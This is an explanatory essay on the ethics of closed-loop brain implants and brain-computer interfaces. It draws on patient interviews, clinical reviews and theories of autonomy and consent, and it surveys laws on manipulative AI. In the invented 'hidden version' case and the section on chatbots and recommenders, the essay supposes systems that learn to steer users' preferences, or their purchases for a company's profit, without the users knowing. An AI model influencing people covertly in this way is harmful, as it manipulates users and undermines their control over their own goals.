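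### A patient who switched the adaptation off

Benjamin, who has Parkinson's disease and had long advocated adaptive DBS, gave it up in September 2026. He explains why in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks, his device often failed to detect a strong beta signal and lowered the current to the minimum his clinic had allowed. That setting suited him while he slept, but during the day it left him slow, with slurred speech and a shuffling walk, and he fell a few times.

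He could not correct the problem himself. With constant stimulation, he had been able to make small adjustments, but in adaptive mode each one required a clinic visit. He went back to constant stimulation "for more control", though he felt guilty about the hours his doctors had spent on the algorithm.

The device responds to the beta rhythm as a proxy for symptoms. Benjamin points out that movement or medication can suppress this rhythm, and that it can fade while symptoms get worse. When the signal is weak, the controller responds as if the patient needed less help. He would like future systems to also use data from wearable sensors, which could detect tremor and walking problems. The neurologist Alfonso Fasano replied in a note to the post that adaptive DBS can already do more than detect beta activity, and that doctors are still learning how to use it.

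One patient's account can't show how often this happens, and his symptoms might have worsened for other reasons during those weeks. But his complaint is about a kind of control that trial results on movement don't measure. He knew what he wanted and could feel the device working against it, but he had no way to signal this to the device. His goals had not changed, and he could protect them by turning the adaptation off because the failure was obvious to him. He might not have noticed if the device had instead made him slightly more impulsive.

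### Six people with an implant that predicted seizures

The advisory implant had two strips of electrodes on the surface of the brain, connected by a wire through the neck to a transmitter below the collarbone. After a period of recording, the researchers trained an algorithm for each patient. A handheld unit then signalled the patient's level of risk with lights and sounds, so that someone at high risk could take medication or go somewhere safe.

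Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who received the implant, five in person for about an hour on average and the sixth by email.

| Patient | Effect on control or confidence | Effect on sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt more in control and took up activities such as cricket | Did not feel changed as a person |
| 2 | Had the confidence to do things he or she would not normally do | Saw the effects as a natural result of the algorithm's development |
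| 3 | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone all the time and became depressed |
| 4 | Ignored the signals | Did not regard the device as part of himself or herself |
| 5 | Gained confidence in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Felt able to do anything she wanted | Said of the device that "it became me" |

The implant delivered no current, so stimulation cannot explain any of these reactions. The patients were responding to information about their own brains. Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy since she was 16 by pretending it did not exist. The unit, which she described as always beeping and always red, made that impossible. She became depressed again and recognised the feeling from before.

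Patient 6 had the opposite experience. At first the device felt like an alien, but later she compared it to a teddy bear that stayed beside her at night. She could bake and take a bath without fear, and she felt she was making better decisions. She said that "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues treat this as a possible distortion in how she saw her abilities, though she experienced it as a recovery. Whether her confidence was justified depends on how reliable the warnings were, which an interview can't establish.

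Gilbert and colleagues concluded that most of the patients had gained control over their daily lives without becoming different people. *Narrative Devices*, which re-examines the interviews, notes that Gilbert's team counted only two of the six accounts as a changed sense of self, and argues that this is too narrow a view of how information can affect identity. The disagreement is partly about what identity means. Of the four kinds of change a BCI can cause, a change in intentions is plain in Patient 1, who made plans that unpredictable seizures had ruled out. But his wish to play cricket may not have been a new preference.

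Because of Patient 3's experience, Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, until more is known, doctors may be justified in refusing such an implant to people who already struggle with how their illness fits their self-image. Six interviews are a weak basis for excluding anyone. Patient 6 had also suffered greatly from how she saw her epilepsy, and the rule could deny someone like her the device that helped her most. Gilbert and colleagues also recommend preparing patients for what constant warnings may feel like, which has less potential to do harm.

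### When the device is removed

Rita Leggett was 49 when she became the fourteenth person to receive the advisory implant, according to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. She had lived with epilepsy since birth. Frederic Gilbert, the ethicist who led the interviews, recalls in Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* that before the operation she could not go to the supermarket alone and barely left the house. The implant changed that, but she later had to have it removed against her wishes.

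Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed a participant in the trial over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer*. She reported a greater capacity to act and a feeling of continuity with the implant, and lasting trauma after its removal. The paper describes her as having been "robbed" of abilities she had acquired through the device, and calls this the first reported case of its kind.

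The implant seems to have increased her autonomy, but it also made that autonomy depend on hardware whose future other people controlled. An assessment done while the device was working would have recorded the increase but missed the dependence.

The case is weaker evidence on whether an implant can create new preferences. She could have kept wanting a device that let her leave the house safely without any change in what she valued. Someone who lost access to an effective drug might grieve too. Her feeling that she had lost a part of herself seems particular to her case, but with one participant, nobody can tell whether the prediction algorithm, her long illness or her personality contributed most to it.

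### Living with a stimulator that works silently

People with the RNS system describe a much less intimate relationship. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) reports ethnographic research at one academic medical centre on how patients and families experienced treatment. According to the publisher's summary, *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients’ sense of self or personality*, the researchers found that the implant did not change patients' personalities or how they saw themselves, but did give them new insight into their illness.

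Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy*, interviewed 11 people with the RNS system and seven who had had brain tissue removed instead. Those with the implant emphasised that it was reversible. One said that if a surgeon took the implant out, "nothing would truly change", a view Leggett seems unlikely to have shared.

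The way the two devices communicate may explain part of the contrast. The RNS system requires nothing of its user, while the advisory implant interrupted its users with forecasts and left them to decide what to do. Patient 3 in the advisory trial received more information than she could bear. One RNS patient, however, wanted more information than the system offered, and found it "really upsetting" to have gone through brain surgery and see nothing of its effects until the doctor went over the data every three months.

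Another participant's seizures stopped after the implantation, and the doctors never switched the stimulation on. If an interviewer had asked how life had changed since receiving the closed-loop brain stimulator, this person could truthfully have described a large change, even though stimulation played no part in it.

### Changed moods, tastes and relationships

Far more people have constant DBS than an adaptive system, so most interviews are about constant DBS. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, reviewed 36 interview and focus-group studies. Of these, 26 involved DBS and 19 involved people with Parkinson's disease.

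Autonomy came up in 20 of the 36. Many users felt they had gained it, because they could do more without help, act spontaneously or look after others again. Some felt they had lost it by becoming dependent on a device and the clinic that adjusts it. Others preferred to leave control of the device to professionals, whom they trusted to keep it safe. Not every user shares Benjamin's wish to adjust his own settings, and a patient can exercise autonomy by choosing to let a doctor decide.

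Some users reported that their preferences had changed, including, for some, what mattered most to them in life. One patient switched from the Rolling Stones and the Beatles to Johnny Cash and attributed the change to the implant. Others became interested in politics or films, or found themselves more irritable or daring. A few had episodes of compulsive shopping, which one patient later called "ridiculous". In the most serious case, a person with Parkinson's disease developed mania and depression after DBS and attempted suicide.

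These reports describe the kind of change that the laboratory experiments on faces produced only weakly. They suggest that stimulating the brain can alter what people want in everyday life. But the stimulation was meant to treat something else, so if the implant did cause the changes involving music and shopping, they were side effects. This differs from a system learning to produce a preference because doing so earns a reward.

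The compulsive shopper later rejected the behaviour. It is harder to know what to do when someone endorses a change that others find alarming. Mosley and colleagues' 2021 study of psychiatric symptoms after DBS, one of the 36, has a quotation in its title: "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". If stimulation has produced both a mood and the wish to keep that mood, a patient asked during stimulation will favour leaving it on. Asking with the stimulation reduced will not settle the matter either, because a person whose symptoms have returned may be no better able to judge.

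The same change can be a side effect in one illness and a success in another. Starke and colleagues point out that greater assertiveness may worry doctors treating Parkinson's disease but please those treating obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Some people with OCD went through a crisis when treatment worked, because their symptoms had filled so much of the day and they now had to find out what they wanted to do with the time.

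Other people also have views on whether a mood comes from the patient or the device. In 2016, Klein and colleagues asked 15 people involved with DBS for depression or OCD about closed-loop devices. According to Starke and colleagues' summary, one source of tension was that family members might blame the device for the patient's behaviour or propose it as the solution to a personal conflict. If a husband is told during an argument that his device's settings need checking, his anger no longer counts as a reason to listen to him, even if the device is working perfectly.

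An adaptive device could make such arguments harder to resolve. With constant stimulation, both partners know that the current was the same yesterday, when he was calm, but an adaptive system may have raised it a minute ago. A log of the current would help if the patient could see it, but a rise just before the outburst would not prove that the device had caused it. His anger might have changed his brain activity first, and the device might have raised the current in response.

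### What clinical studies of closed-loop devices measured

Researchers running trials have seldom examined these questions systematically, although they see patients repeatedly and know their device settings. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems, mostly for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and tremor. Only one study included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues, and none evaluated how the system affected patients' identity.

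Quality of life received somewhat more attention. Nine studies measured it before treatment and 15 afterwards. Nine compared scores on standard questionnaires from before and after treatment, and all nine reported significant improvement. The questionnaires, designed for people with epilepsy, include items on memory and mood as well as seizures.

That result is encouraging but rests on fewer people than it seems to. Three of the nine studies list 256 participants with the same average age and the same proportions of men and women, and two more list 191. The main RNS trial had 191 participants and an earlier one had 65, for a total of 256. So five of the nine studies appear to follow largely the same group of patients. A better score also doesn't show that someone's autonomy is intact. The score would rise if a person were happier and had fewer seizures, even if they wanted different things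 from before.

Patients and families contributed to 41 of the 66 studies, but mostly by reporting seizures, side effects and how well they tolerated the treatment. Three studies found that stimulation had no effect on mood, and one found a slight decline. Four studies reported suicidal thoughts or acts. In one long-term study of the RNS system, 9.8% of participants had such an event, and most of them had a history of depression. The sham-controlled trial found no significant difference between stimulated and unstimulated patients. Depression is common in severe epilepsy, so without the sham group these events could easily have been attributed to the implant. Haag and colleagues still recommend closer monitoring, which seems right because a trial of this size could miss a rare effect.

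A measure of symptoms is a poor guide to what patients want. One person with tremor chose to leave the system off because using it would drain the battery and bring forward the next operation to replace it. By the usual measure, the treatment had failed to control the tremor, but the patient had decided that delaying surgery mattered more.

The ethics literature also contains little empirical evidence. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 publications. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews or similar texts, ten reported interviews, and two contained quantitative data.

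### Why it is hard to tell what the implant changed

People receive these implants when something is already altering their brain. Parkinson's disease can affect mood and thinking as it progresses, and some of the drugs for it can cause compulsive shopping or gambling. Doctors often change the dose of these drugs after the operation. When a patient becomes reckless in the following months, the stimulation, the drugs and the disease are all plausible causes. Relief from symptoms can also change behavior. Someone who can walk again may become bolder even if stimulation has no direct effect on boldness.

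Isolating the effect of the adaptation is even harder. The two comparisons of adaptive and constant DBS in Lu and Miao's review concern movement and side effects, and the interview studies generally have no comparison group. Starke and colleagues found little research on closed-loop devices that use AI, in a search that ended in January 2022, three years before the FDA approved adaptive DBS. The studies they reviewed all came from Western countries, and none followed people for more than a year, so they could easily have missed a slow change in what someone cares about.

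People may not notice that their preferences have changed. To report a change, they have to remember the old preference accurately, and they judge it by their current standards. The person who turned to Johnny Cash had a favourite band to compare with, but few people have such a clear record of how patient they used to be. Gilbert and colleagues warn that someone can become estranged from their former self without noticing. The participants who learned to like or dislike faces could not tell which way they had been trained.

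People may also misjudge where an action came from. *Consent in flux* cites interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the system made a mistake. After a wrong command, one user got cross with themselves for not concentrating properly. One would expect people who were watching for a machine's influence to blame the machine instead. Relatives can notice some changes that the patient misses, but they have their own preferences about who the patient should be.

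Adaptive DBS offers a better test, because doctors can switch the same implant between adaptive and constant stimulation. Before surgery, researchers could ask patients to write down their goals and how they would want to handle a few realistic choices, such as a large purchase or a dispute at work. After surgery, each patient would spend some weeks in each mode, in random order, with drug doses kept as steady as is safe. Interviewers who did not know which mode was on would repeat the questions and speak to a relative separately. The patients would then see their original answers and say which changes they endorsed.

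If a preference came and went with the mode, that would suggest the adaptation caused it. If it appeared after surgery and stayed in both modes, the adaptation would be a less likely cause, and the researchers would need a comparison group still waiting for an implant to interpret it. Keeping patients unaware of the mode could also be difficult. In three of the studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed, patients could tell whether the system was on, and Benjamin noticed on his own that his current had dropped.

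## Ethical arguments about influence and autonomy

Even if a well-run trial found that an implant had changed what a patient wanted, ethicists would still have to decide whether the change wronged the patient. People's wishes change all the time, and a treatment for depression is supposed to change how someone feels about their life.

### When a change is a wrong

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, distinguish interfering with a mind from violating someone's rights. A flash of lightning that sets off an epileptic seizure violates nobody's rights, because lightning cannot follow moral rules. A doctor who significantly alters a patient's mental state with a magnetic stimulator, without consent, does violate the patient's rights. People who upset themselves by recalling a traumatic memory presumably don't violate their own.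 On this view, a mental change violates the user's rights only if another moral agent caused it without the user's consent.

With an adaptive implant, no doctor decides on each pulse, so it is unclear who the other agent is. Tesink and colleagues consider whether the device could be that agent. Some philosophers count a machine as a moral agent if it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive and its actions have moral consequences, while others also require consciousness. Even if the device qualified, it might be so involved in the user's thinking that the two formed a single agent, in which case the device arguably could not violate the user's rights.

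If a user and their device count as a single agent, then the more deeply the device shapes the user's thinking, the less it can wrong them, which is an awkward result. But whoever chose what the device optimises is still separate from the user, however closely the device works with the brain. We can therefore ask whether a company or clinic wronged a user without first settling whether machines are moral agents.

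### A violinist who stops caring about the orchestra

Elena, an invented patient, has wanted since childhood to win a place in a major orchestra, but severe depression has kept her from practising for ten years. She receives an implant that detects activity linked to her low mood and adjusts its stimulation. Six months later she sleeps well, sees friends and teaches children the violin, and she no longer cares about the orchestra. Her brother finds this disturbing, but she is glad to be rid of the ambition. Something similar may happen to real patients. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review, cites a report of deep brain stimulation causing a patient to lose interest in a former preoccupation.

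The case has two versions. In the open version, the doctors warned Elena that her interests might change, the device responds only to her low mood, and her ambition fades as she recovers. In the hidden version, the device learns by trial and error which pulses keep the low-mood signal down. Thinking about auditions makes her anxious, so the device ends up damping her interest in them whenever it returns. Nobody planned this or tells her about it. Today's threshold-based implants could not learn this strategy, but a device that learned from a reward might.

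#### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to have, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017) explain in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* that, on his account, people act autonomously when the desires they act on fit their second-order desires. Elena doesn't want to audition and is glad not to want to, so by this standard she is autonomous in both versions.

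Beeker and colleagues apply Frankfurt's account to Parkinson's patients whose behaviour changed during DBS. One man who had been physically disabled for years bought a car he would never be able to drive. They think it unlikely that such behaviour matched his higher-order desires. Another man began to write religious poems, though he had never shown an interest in religion, and they could not tell whether this was a manic fantasy or a wish he had suppressed. Frankfurt's test gives a clear answer only if someone knows what the person wants to want, and case reports rarely include this information.

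A device could also change both levels of desire at once. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) describes someone who gets a BCI to lose an addictive personality. This seems benign because the person wanted the change beforehand, but Gordon and Seth find the case much trickier if the BCI itself produced the wish to change. Elena's gladness may also have come from her implant, and Frankfurt's test gives no grounds for discounting it if so.

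#### A history free of manipulation

On a historical account, Elena's autonomy depends on how she came to stop caring. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which someone brainwashes a good person into doing bad things. The brainwashed person acts intentionally, but we would not hold her morally responsible.

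*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, uses a definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum to separate manipulation from ordinary influence. Under this definition, one party manipulates another by exploiting an informational advantage that the other cannot detect or resist. The hidden version of Elena's case, unlike the open version, comes close to manipulation because the device acts on brain signals she cannot see, for a purpose she does not know.

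Nobody in the hidden version meant to manipulate Elena, which may make her doctors and the manufacturer less blameworthy but doesn't change how her attitude came about. It is harder to say which histories keep an attitude from being autonomous, because nobody chooses their upbringing either, and Elena's parents may have pushed her towards the violin before she could object. Someone could tell her how the device changed her attitude and ask whether she still stands by it, but the change might already affect her answer.

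#### Support from relationships

In 2017, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues applied a relational account of autonomy to psychiatric DBS. The account starts from the fact that nobody governs their life entirely alone. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (2021) draws on disability theory to argue that neural devices assist their users' agency much as caregivers and family do. On this view, Elena's autonomy depends on whether the implant and the people around her help her work out what she cares about and act on it.

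*Deep brain stimulation and relational agency* discusses the idea that a stimulator is less than a fellow agent but more than a prop, because users must sometimes "negotiate and collaborate" with it. In the open version, Elena can negotiate. She can ask the clinic to lower the current for a month, play for her old teacher and argue with her brother about whether she has changed for the better. In the hidden version, nothing she says can change what the device does to her, and a friend who behaved that way would not be supporting her.

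The relational account is less helpful when the relationships are part of the problem. Elena's brother may miss having a sister with a brilliant future, and a clinic may find a contented patient easier to treat than an ambitious one. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies* also calls for more clarity about what agency and identity mean in Goering and colleagues' argument. Still, anyone who thinks the hidden version wrongs Elena even though she is happy with the result has to give some weight to her history or her relationships, because her endorsement alone can't explain the wrong.

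### Who is responsible for an assisted act

Yuste, Goering and Arcas (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, imagine a paralysed man who is frustrated with his research team on the day his robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts a research assistant. He apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction, but wonders whether his frustration played a part. Yuste and colleagues warn that people may struggle to claim actions as their own if a device uses something like auto-complete to turn intentions into actions faster.

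Whether the man is responsible depends on details that the story leaves open. People often hold back angry impulses. If the decoder turned a passing impulse into a movement before he could stop it, blaming him would be unfair. If he could have cancelled the movement but let it happen, he is at least partly responsible. If the assistance layer set the grip strength, his frustration may have had nothing to do with it. A log of the decoded commands and the AI's changes to them would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would not show whether he had time to reconsider.

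According to Tesink and colleagues, Kellmeyer and colleagues argued in 2016 that a closed-loop medical device meets the criteria for moral agency if its machine-learning algorithms are so complex that even its designers cannot predict its behaviour. But this is a poor reason to shift responsibility to the device, because a machine cannot compensate anyone and its makers chose to release something they could not predict. Richter holds that only people can be responsible, namely patients, clinicians, researchers and developers.

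Users' feelings of responsibility are not a reliable guide to how responsibility should be divided. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in *NanoEthics*, describes a German survey by Schmid and colleagues that found strong support for holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. In another study by the same researchers, users tended to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions, but users interviewed by Kögel and colleagues tended to blame themselves.

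### Influence the user cannot detect

A BCI might override a command without the user realising it. Gordon and Seth point out that this would undermine the user's ability to make choices in line with their intentions, whether the cause was malice or bad design. Users might also fail to notice slow changes in themselves. Experiments on "change blindness" have found that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change, and Gordon and Seth think the same applies to gradual changes in the self. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a controller that keeps learning might slowly depart from the behaviour its makers had validated, and that neither patient nor clinician could see why it made a given decision.

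Some unnoticed influences are acceptable, because whether a device's purpose is secret matters more than whether its user can feel it working. Few people would call a heart pacemaker manipulative, even though its owner doesn't notice it, because the owner knows what it is for. In the hidden version of Elena's case, she doesn't know what the device has come to do, so she has no opportunity to object.

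Asking the user's permission each time would make the influence visible but is hardly practical. Richter discusses Cora, a fictional woman with a depression implant, invented by Schönau and colleagues. Her sadness at a funeral is appropriate, but the device tracks only her brain activity, not where she is. Richter wants Cora to have a say before the device stimulates, but concedes that asking her several times a day seems impractical. Asking could also burden her with having to understand how the device behaves in every situation. Richter also suggests an off switch, which would let her pause the device before the funeral. A switch would not help Elena in the hidden version, because she has no reason to use it.

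### Consent from an earlier self

Doctors could at least warn patients that their goals might change. Yuste and colleagues noted in 2017 that consent forms typically covered the physical risks of surgery but not possible effects on mood, personality or sense of self. But even with a complete form, Elena cannot know before the operation what it will be like not to care about the orchestra.

*Consent in flux* calls this a diachronic consent problem, one that arises over time. It occurs when someone agrees to a future step without the experience needed to judge it, the device then changes that person in relevant ways, and enforcing the agreement would harm them in a way they could not have fully appreciated beforehand. The paper's main example is an agreement to have an implant removed when a study ends. Such consent can be valid for the surgery and the research without settling what should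 happen to someone who now experiences the device as part of themselves. The paper therefore recommends asking for consent again during use. This is still a minority approach. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* (Robertson, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 sets of guidelines, of which 17 discussed informed consent and seven treated it as an ongoing process.

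Suppose before surgery Elena wrote, "If I lose interest in the orchestra, turn the device down." Six months later the clinic offers to do so, and she refuses. The reasoning in *Consent in flux* supports following her present wish if she is competent, because doctors generally don't hold competent patients to advance directives they have since rejected. Richter similarly argues that removing a BCI because its user's personality has changed would be too intrusive, even if the user asked for it beforehand. But Richter thinks advance instructions could help when patients can no longer decide, as in an untreatable manic state.

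It can be hard to say whether a person's state with stimulation or without it should count. Richter describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under deep brain stimulation. His doctors did not consider him competent to consent while the device was on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt authentic with stimulation and alienated without it. Walter Glannon saw a paradox in that the man would lose his autonomy by autonomously deciding to accept treatment. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative because it is not based on the patient's testimony.

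Carroll and colleagues' comparison of rules showed that always siding with the earlier self, or always with the later one, can go wrong. A clinic could instead treat Elena's letter as a reason to review her case. It could show her the letter, explain how the device had behaved and, if she agreed, lower the current for a trial period. If she still preferred her new life afterwards, the clinic would have good reason to respect her choice.

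### Every teacher changes a student

All learning changes people, so the fact that a BCI does too may not be a reason to object to it. Elena's violin teacher inspired her ambition and may have changed her brain more than the implant did. Gordon and Seth cite the "extended mind" view, which holds that even notebooks and phones can be part of how someone thinks.

This is a good objection to the idea that changing a user is wrong in itself, but some ways of changing people are worse than others. Elena knew that she was having lessons, and she could dispute what her teacher told her. Gordon and Seth similarly argue that people usually learn a new language on purpose and can still speak their old one, whereas a BCI could alter habits of thought so subtly that its user would hardly notice.

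Reversibility also matters. Elena had years to find out whether the violin suited her, and she could have stopped at any time. *Losing Meaning* describes DBS as capable of causing fast and far-reaching changes. A clinic can turn the current down, which makes stimulation easier to reverse than an upbringing in some respects, but it can't restore a career that Elena abandoned in the meantime.

Influence can be wrong even when it is open and reversible, if it serves someone else's goal at the user's expense. A violin teacher who praised a student mainly to sell her expensive violins would wrong her, even if the student knew about the sales and could leave. A BCI company would likewise wrong its users if it steered them towards whatever kept them subscribed.

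### Illness restricts autonomy too

Beeker and colleagues compare life with an implant to life with severe depression, not to perfect health. In one of the largest trials they cite, patients' current depressive episode had lasted 10.8 years on average. Such patients may wholeheartedly want to get up, go to work and meet friends, but be unable to. In Frankfurt's terms, their second-order desires are intact, but the patients can't act on them.

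About half of the patients in the main pilot studies of deep brain stimulation (DBS) improved by at least 50% on a standard depression scale, although in one later multicentre study only 3 of 15 responded. Some patients below that threshold still became more active or returned to part-time work. Beeker and colleagues conclude that DBS is more likely to increase depressed patients' autonomy than to reduce it. Two of the three disclosed funding or fees from makers of DBS devices, but this does not determine whether their argument is sound. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations* adds that ruling out any change to personality would prolong suffering when a trait is highly pathological.

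The argument is persuasive about people's ability to act on their wishes. But by the same logic, the implant should have helped Elena prepare for auditions, which her depression had kept her from doing. Instead, she lost the wish to audition. Perhaps the ambition was part of her illness and rested on a belief that she was worthless without success, in which case losing it could be part of her recovery. Or it may have been easier for the device to reduce the longing than to improve her mood.

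Whether the implant restored Elena's autonomy therefore depends on whether it served her goals or only optimized the signal it measured. A depression score would look good in either case. Beeker and colleagues support including goals that patients define themselves when assessing DBS, and they accept that these goals may change.

The case for restoration is stronger for someone who is fully conscious but cannot speak. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that for such people, declining to use AI-enabled BCIs is not ethically neutral. A speech BCI gives them a way to refuse, complain and change their minds, and all the safeguards discussed here depend on that ability.

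### Choosing to delegate

People can also exercise their autonomy by handing over control. Richter sets out when they can delegate to a BCI and makes autonomy the foundation of BCI ethics. He disagrees with Schönau and colleagues, who treat agency as more basic. Richter argues that behaviour counts as action only if the agent can take a stance towards it, which requires autonomy. Sugar dissolving in water, for example, is not an action. Richter adapts three levels of autonomy from the philosopher Christoph Hubig.

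| Level | What it involves | Example | Can a person delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Choosing the means to a given end | A driver-assistance system | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Choosing or ranking goals within a given framework | A self-driving car that picks a detour | Partly, if people can interrupt it |
| Moral | Recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting | A person who keeps a promise | No |

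Richter's principle is that users may delegate operational or strategic autonomy to a BCI if doing so preserves or increases their own autonomy. Problems arise when the system chooses, changes or reorders goals in ways the user cannot understand, assess, challenge or interrupt. An implant that only interrupts seizures meets this standard fairly easily. The device in the hidden version of Elena's case does not, because she doesn't know that it is working against one of her goals.

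The levels are harder to apply to AI that handles language. Richter places a spelling system for people with ALS at the operational level because it reacts to the patient's input and does not choose the letters itself. But a language model that seems to select only the means can also change the end, for example by replacing "niece" with "nurse" and so changing whom the patient asks for.

Mood is also harder to delegate than movement. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", but thought that mood, anxiety and energy were much closer to a person's core. Someone who lets a device control their tremor can judge the results with an unchanged mind, but if it controls their mood, they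 may also be handing over part of the judgement about whether to continue. Delegation remains the user's choice only if they can take control back and the device does not weaken their wish to do so.

Keeping control also burdens users. Kellmeyer and colleagues, whom Richter quotes, note that a device that informs patients about their seizures gives them more control but also requires them to act in the safest way. Gordon and Seth discuss a more general worry, which the philosopher Michael Sandel calls hyperagency. The more people can do, the more responsible they become for how their lives go, and the fewer excuses they have for bad choices.

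Gordon and Seth are less confident than Richter that autonomy can serve as a foundation, because they doubt that people have a single, stable self to govern. If the true self consists of fixed traits, an implant that alters them makes its user less authentic. If it consists of values that people endorse on reflection, a user who endorses the implant loses no authenticity. If the self is always changing, a user can stay true to it as it changes, but an implant might speed up the change or push it in a direction that suits its provider. The two positions differ partly because Richter writes mainly about patients, for whom a BCI can restore lost abilities, while Gordon and Seth write about enhancing people who may have no illness, and so no medical benefit to weigh against the risks. Gordon and Seth favour a middle way between unrestricted development and a ban on non-medical uses.

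### Chatbots and recommenders

Yuste and colleagues wrote that their concerns about neurotechnology also apply to AI, and most of these arguments apply to systems without electrodes. A recommender system can serve its owner's goal and shift people's tastes too slowly for them to notice, and most users of the biased writing assistants didn't notice the bias. If hidden purposes, irreversible effects and someone else's goals can make a BCI's influence wrong, they can also make a phone app's influence wrong.

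Gordon and Seth ask why the skull should matter, given that social media already collects personal data and exposes people to manipulation. They reject the idea that the skull encloses a sacrosanct conscious agent who directs behaviour. They suggest, more modestly, that once a technology has crossed this boundary, no further boundaries remain. This is a reason for caution, but practical differences are more useful for comparing a particular implant with a particular chatbot.

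| | Chatbot or recommender | Adaptive BCI |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Clicks, ratings and messages | Brain activity, sometimes within a fraction of a second |
| Withholding a response | Users can stop rating or give a false answer | Some brain responses are involuntary |
| Reflecting on the influence | Users can reread a message and reject it | An electrical pulse contains no message to consider |
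| Leaving | Users can close the account | Removing an implant takes surgery, and symptoms may return |

Faster feedback matters ethically because it can remove a chance for the patient to influence treatment. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* explains that adjustments to conventional DBS depend on the patient's assessment of how they feel. A closed-loop device might respond as the brain activity occurs, or even pre-empt a symptom, before the patient has anything to assess.

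Users have some ability to withhold brain responses. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites an fMRI study in which participants could deliberately disrupt a language decoder by thinking of something else. But this takes effort, and they have to know the decoder is running. Chatbots and recommenders can also use behaviour that people barely control, such as how long they pause over a video.

A user's chance to reflect depends more on how a system acts than on how it reads the user. A BCI that displays suggested replies leaves its user as free to reject them as a chatbot does, apart from the effort of composing an alternative, whereas stimulation gives the user no suggestion to accept or reject.

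Chatbots can influence people through arguments, flattery and companionship tailored to the person, while an implant like Elena's can only vary a current. A system that combined the two could be harder to resist than either alone. Gordon and Seth note the concern that information about people's mental activity could help others optimise the content and timing of persuasion. For example, a chatbot with access to its user's brain responses could revise an argument before the user had decided what to think of it.

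## What laws and international standards say about influence on the brain

Some countries already outlaw some of the influences that ethicists object to, but not others. An invented product helps to show which. A company sells a gaming headset that records EEG so that players can select objects without their hands. The game also displays branded clothes, drinks and gadgets. Software measures the player's brain response to each item. The company rewards the software for sales, so it learns which items to show and when. After a year, the average player spends €30 a month more on these brands than they would without the software. Players like what they buy, and the terms of service mention only "personalised content".

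### Collecting brain data and changing minds

The headset collects neural data and changes what players buy, which lawmakers usually treat as separate issues. A company can follow strict rules on data and still influence its users. It could ask for consent to record, process every signal inside the headset and delete it a second later, keeping only what the software had learned, and players would spend just as much. A company could also violate its customers' privacy without influencing them, for example by secretly selling its recordings to an insurer.

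| Instrument | Collecting neural data | Changing a person's mind | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans or restricts AI that infers emotions and some sensitive traits | Bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive AI if significant harm is likely | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2025) | Asks states to protect personal data | Addresses manipulative recommender systems and neuromarketing | No |
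| European Group on Ethics statement (2026) | Asks for stronger protection of brain data and of what companies infer from it | Warns about feedback loops that shape thinking | No |
| UN Secretary-General's report (2026) | Asks for the highest level of legal protection | Asks states to ban coercive brain stimulation in justice systems | No |
| US consumer-protection and contract law | Applies if a company treats people unfairly or misleads them | Covers unfair or deceptive selling and undue influence | Yes |
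| Neural-data laws in four US states | Give people rights over their data | No specific rule | Yes |
| Chile's constitution | Protects information from brain activity | Protects brain activity and psychological integrity | Yes |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, so whether it covers a brain interface depends on the interface's software. Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act does not apply to systems that only follow rules written by people, without any learning, reasoning or modelling. An epilepsy implant that sends a pulse whenever a signal crosses a fixed threshold may therefore fall outside the Act. The Act does cover the headset, because its software learns.

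Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets three conditions together:

- It uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
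- It causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

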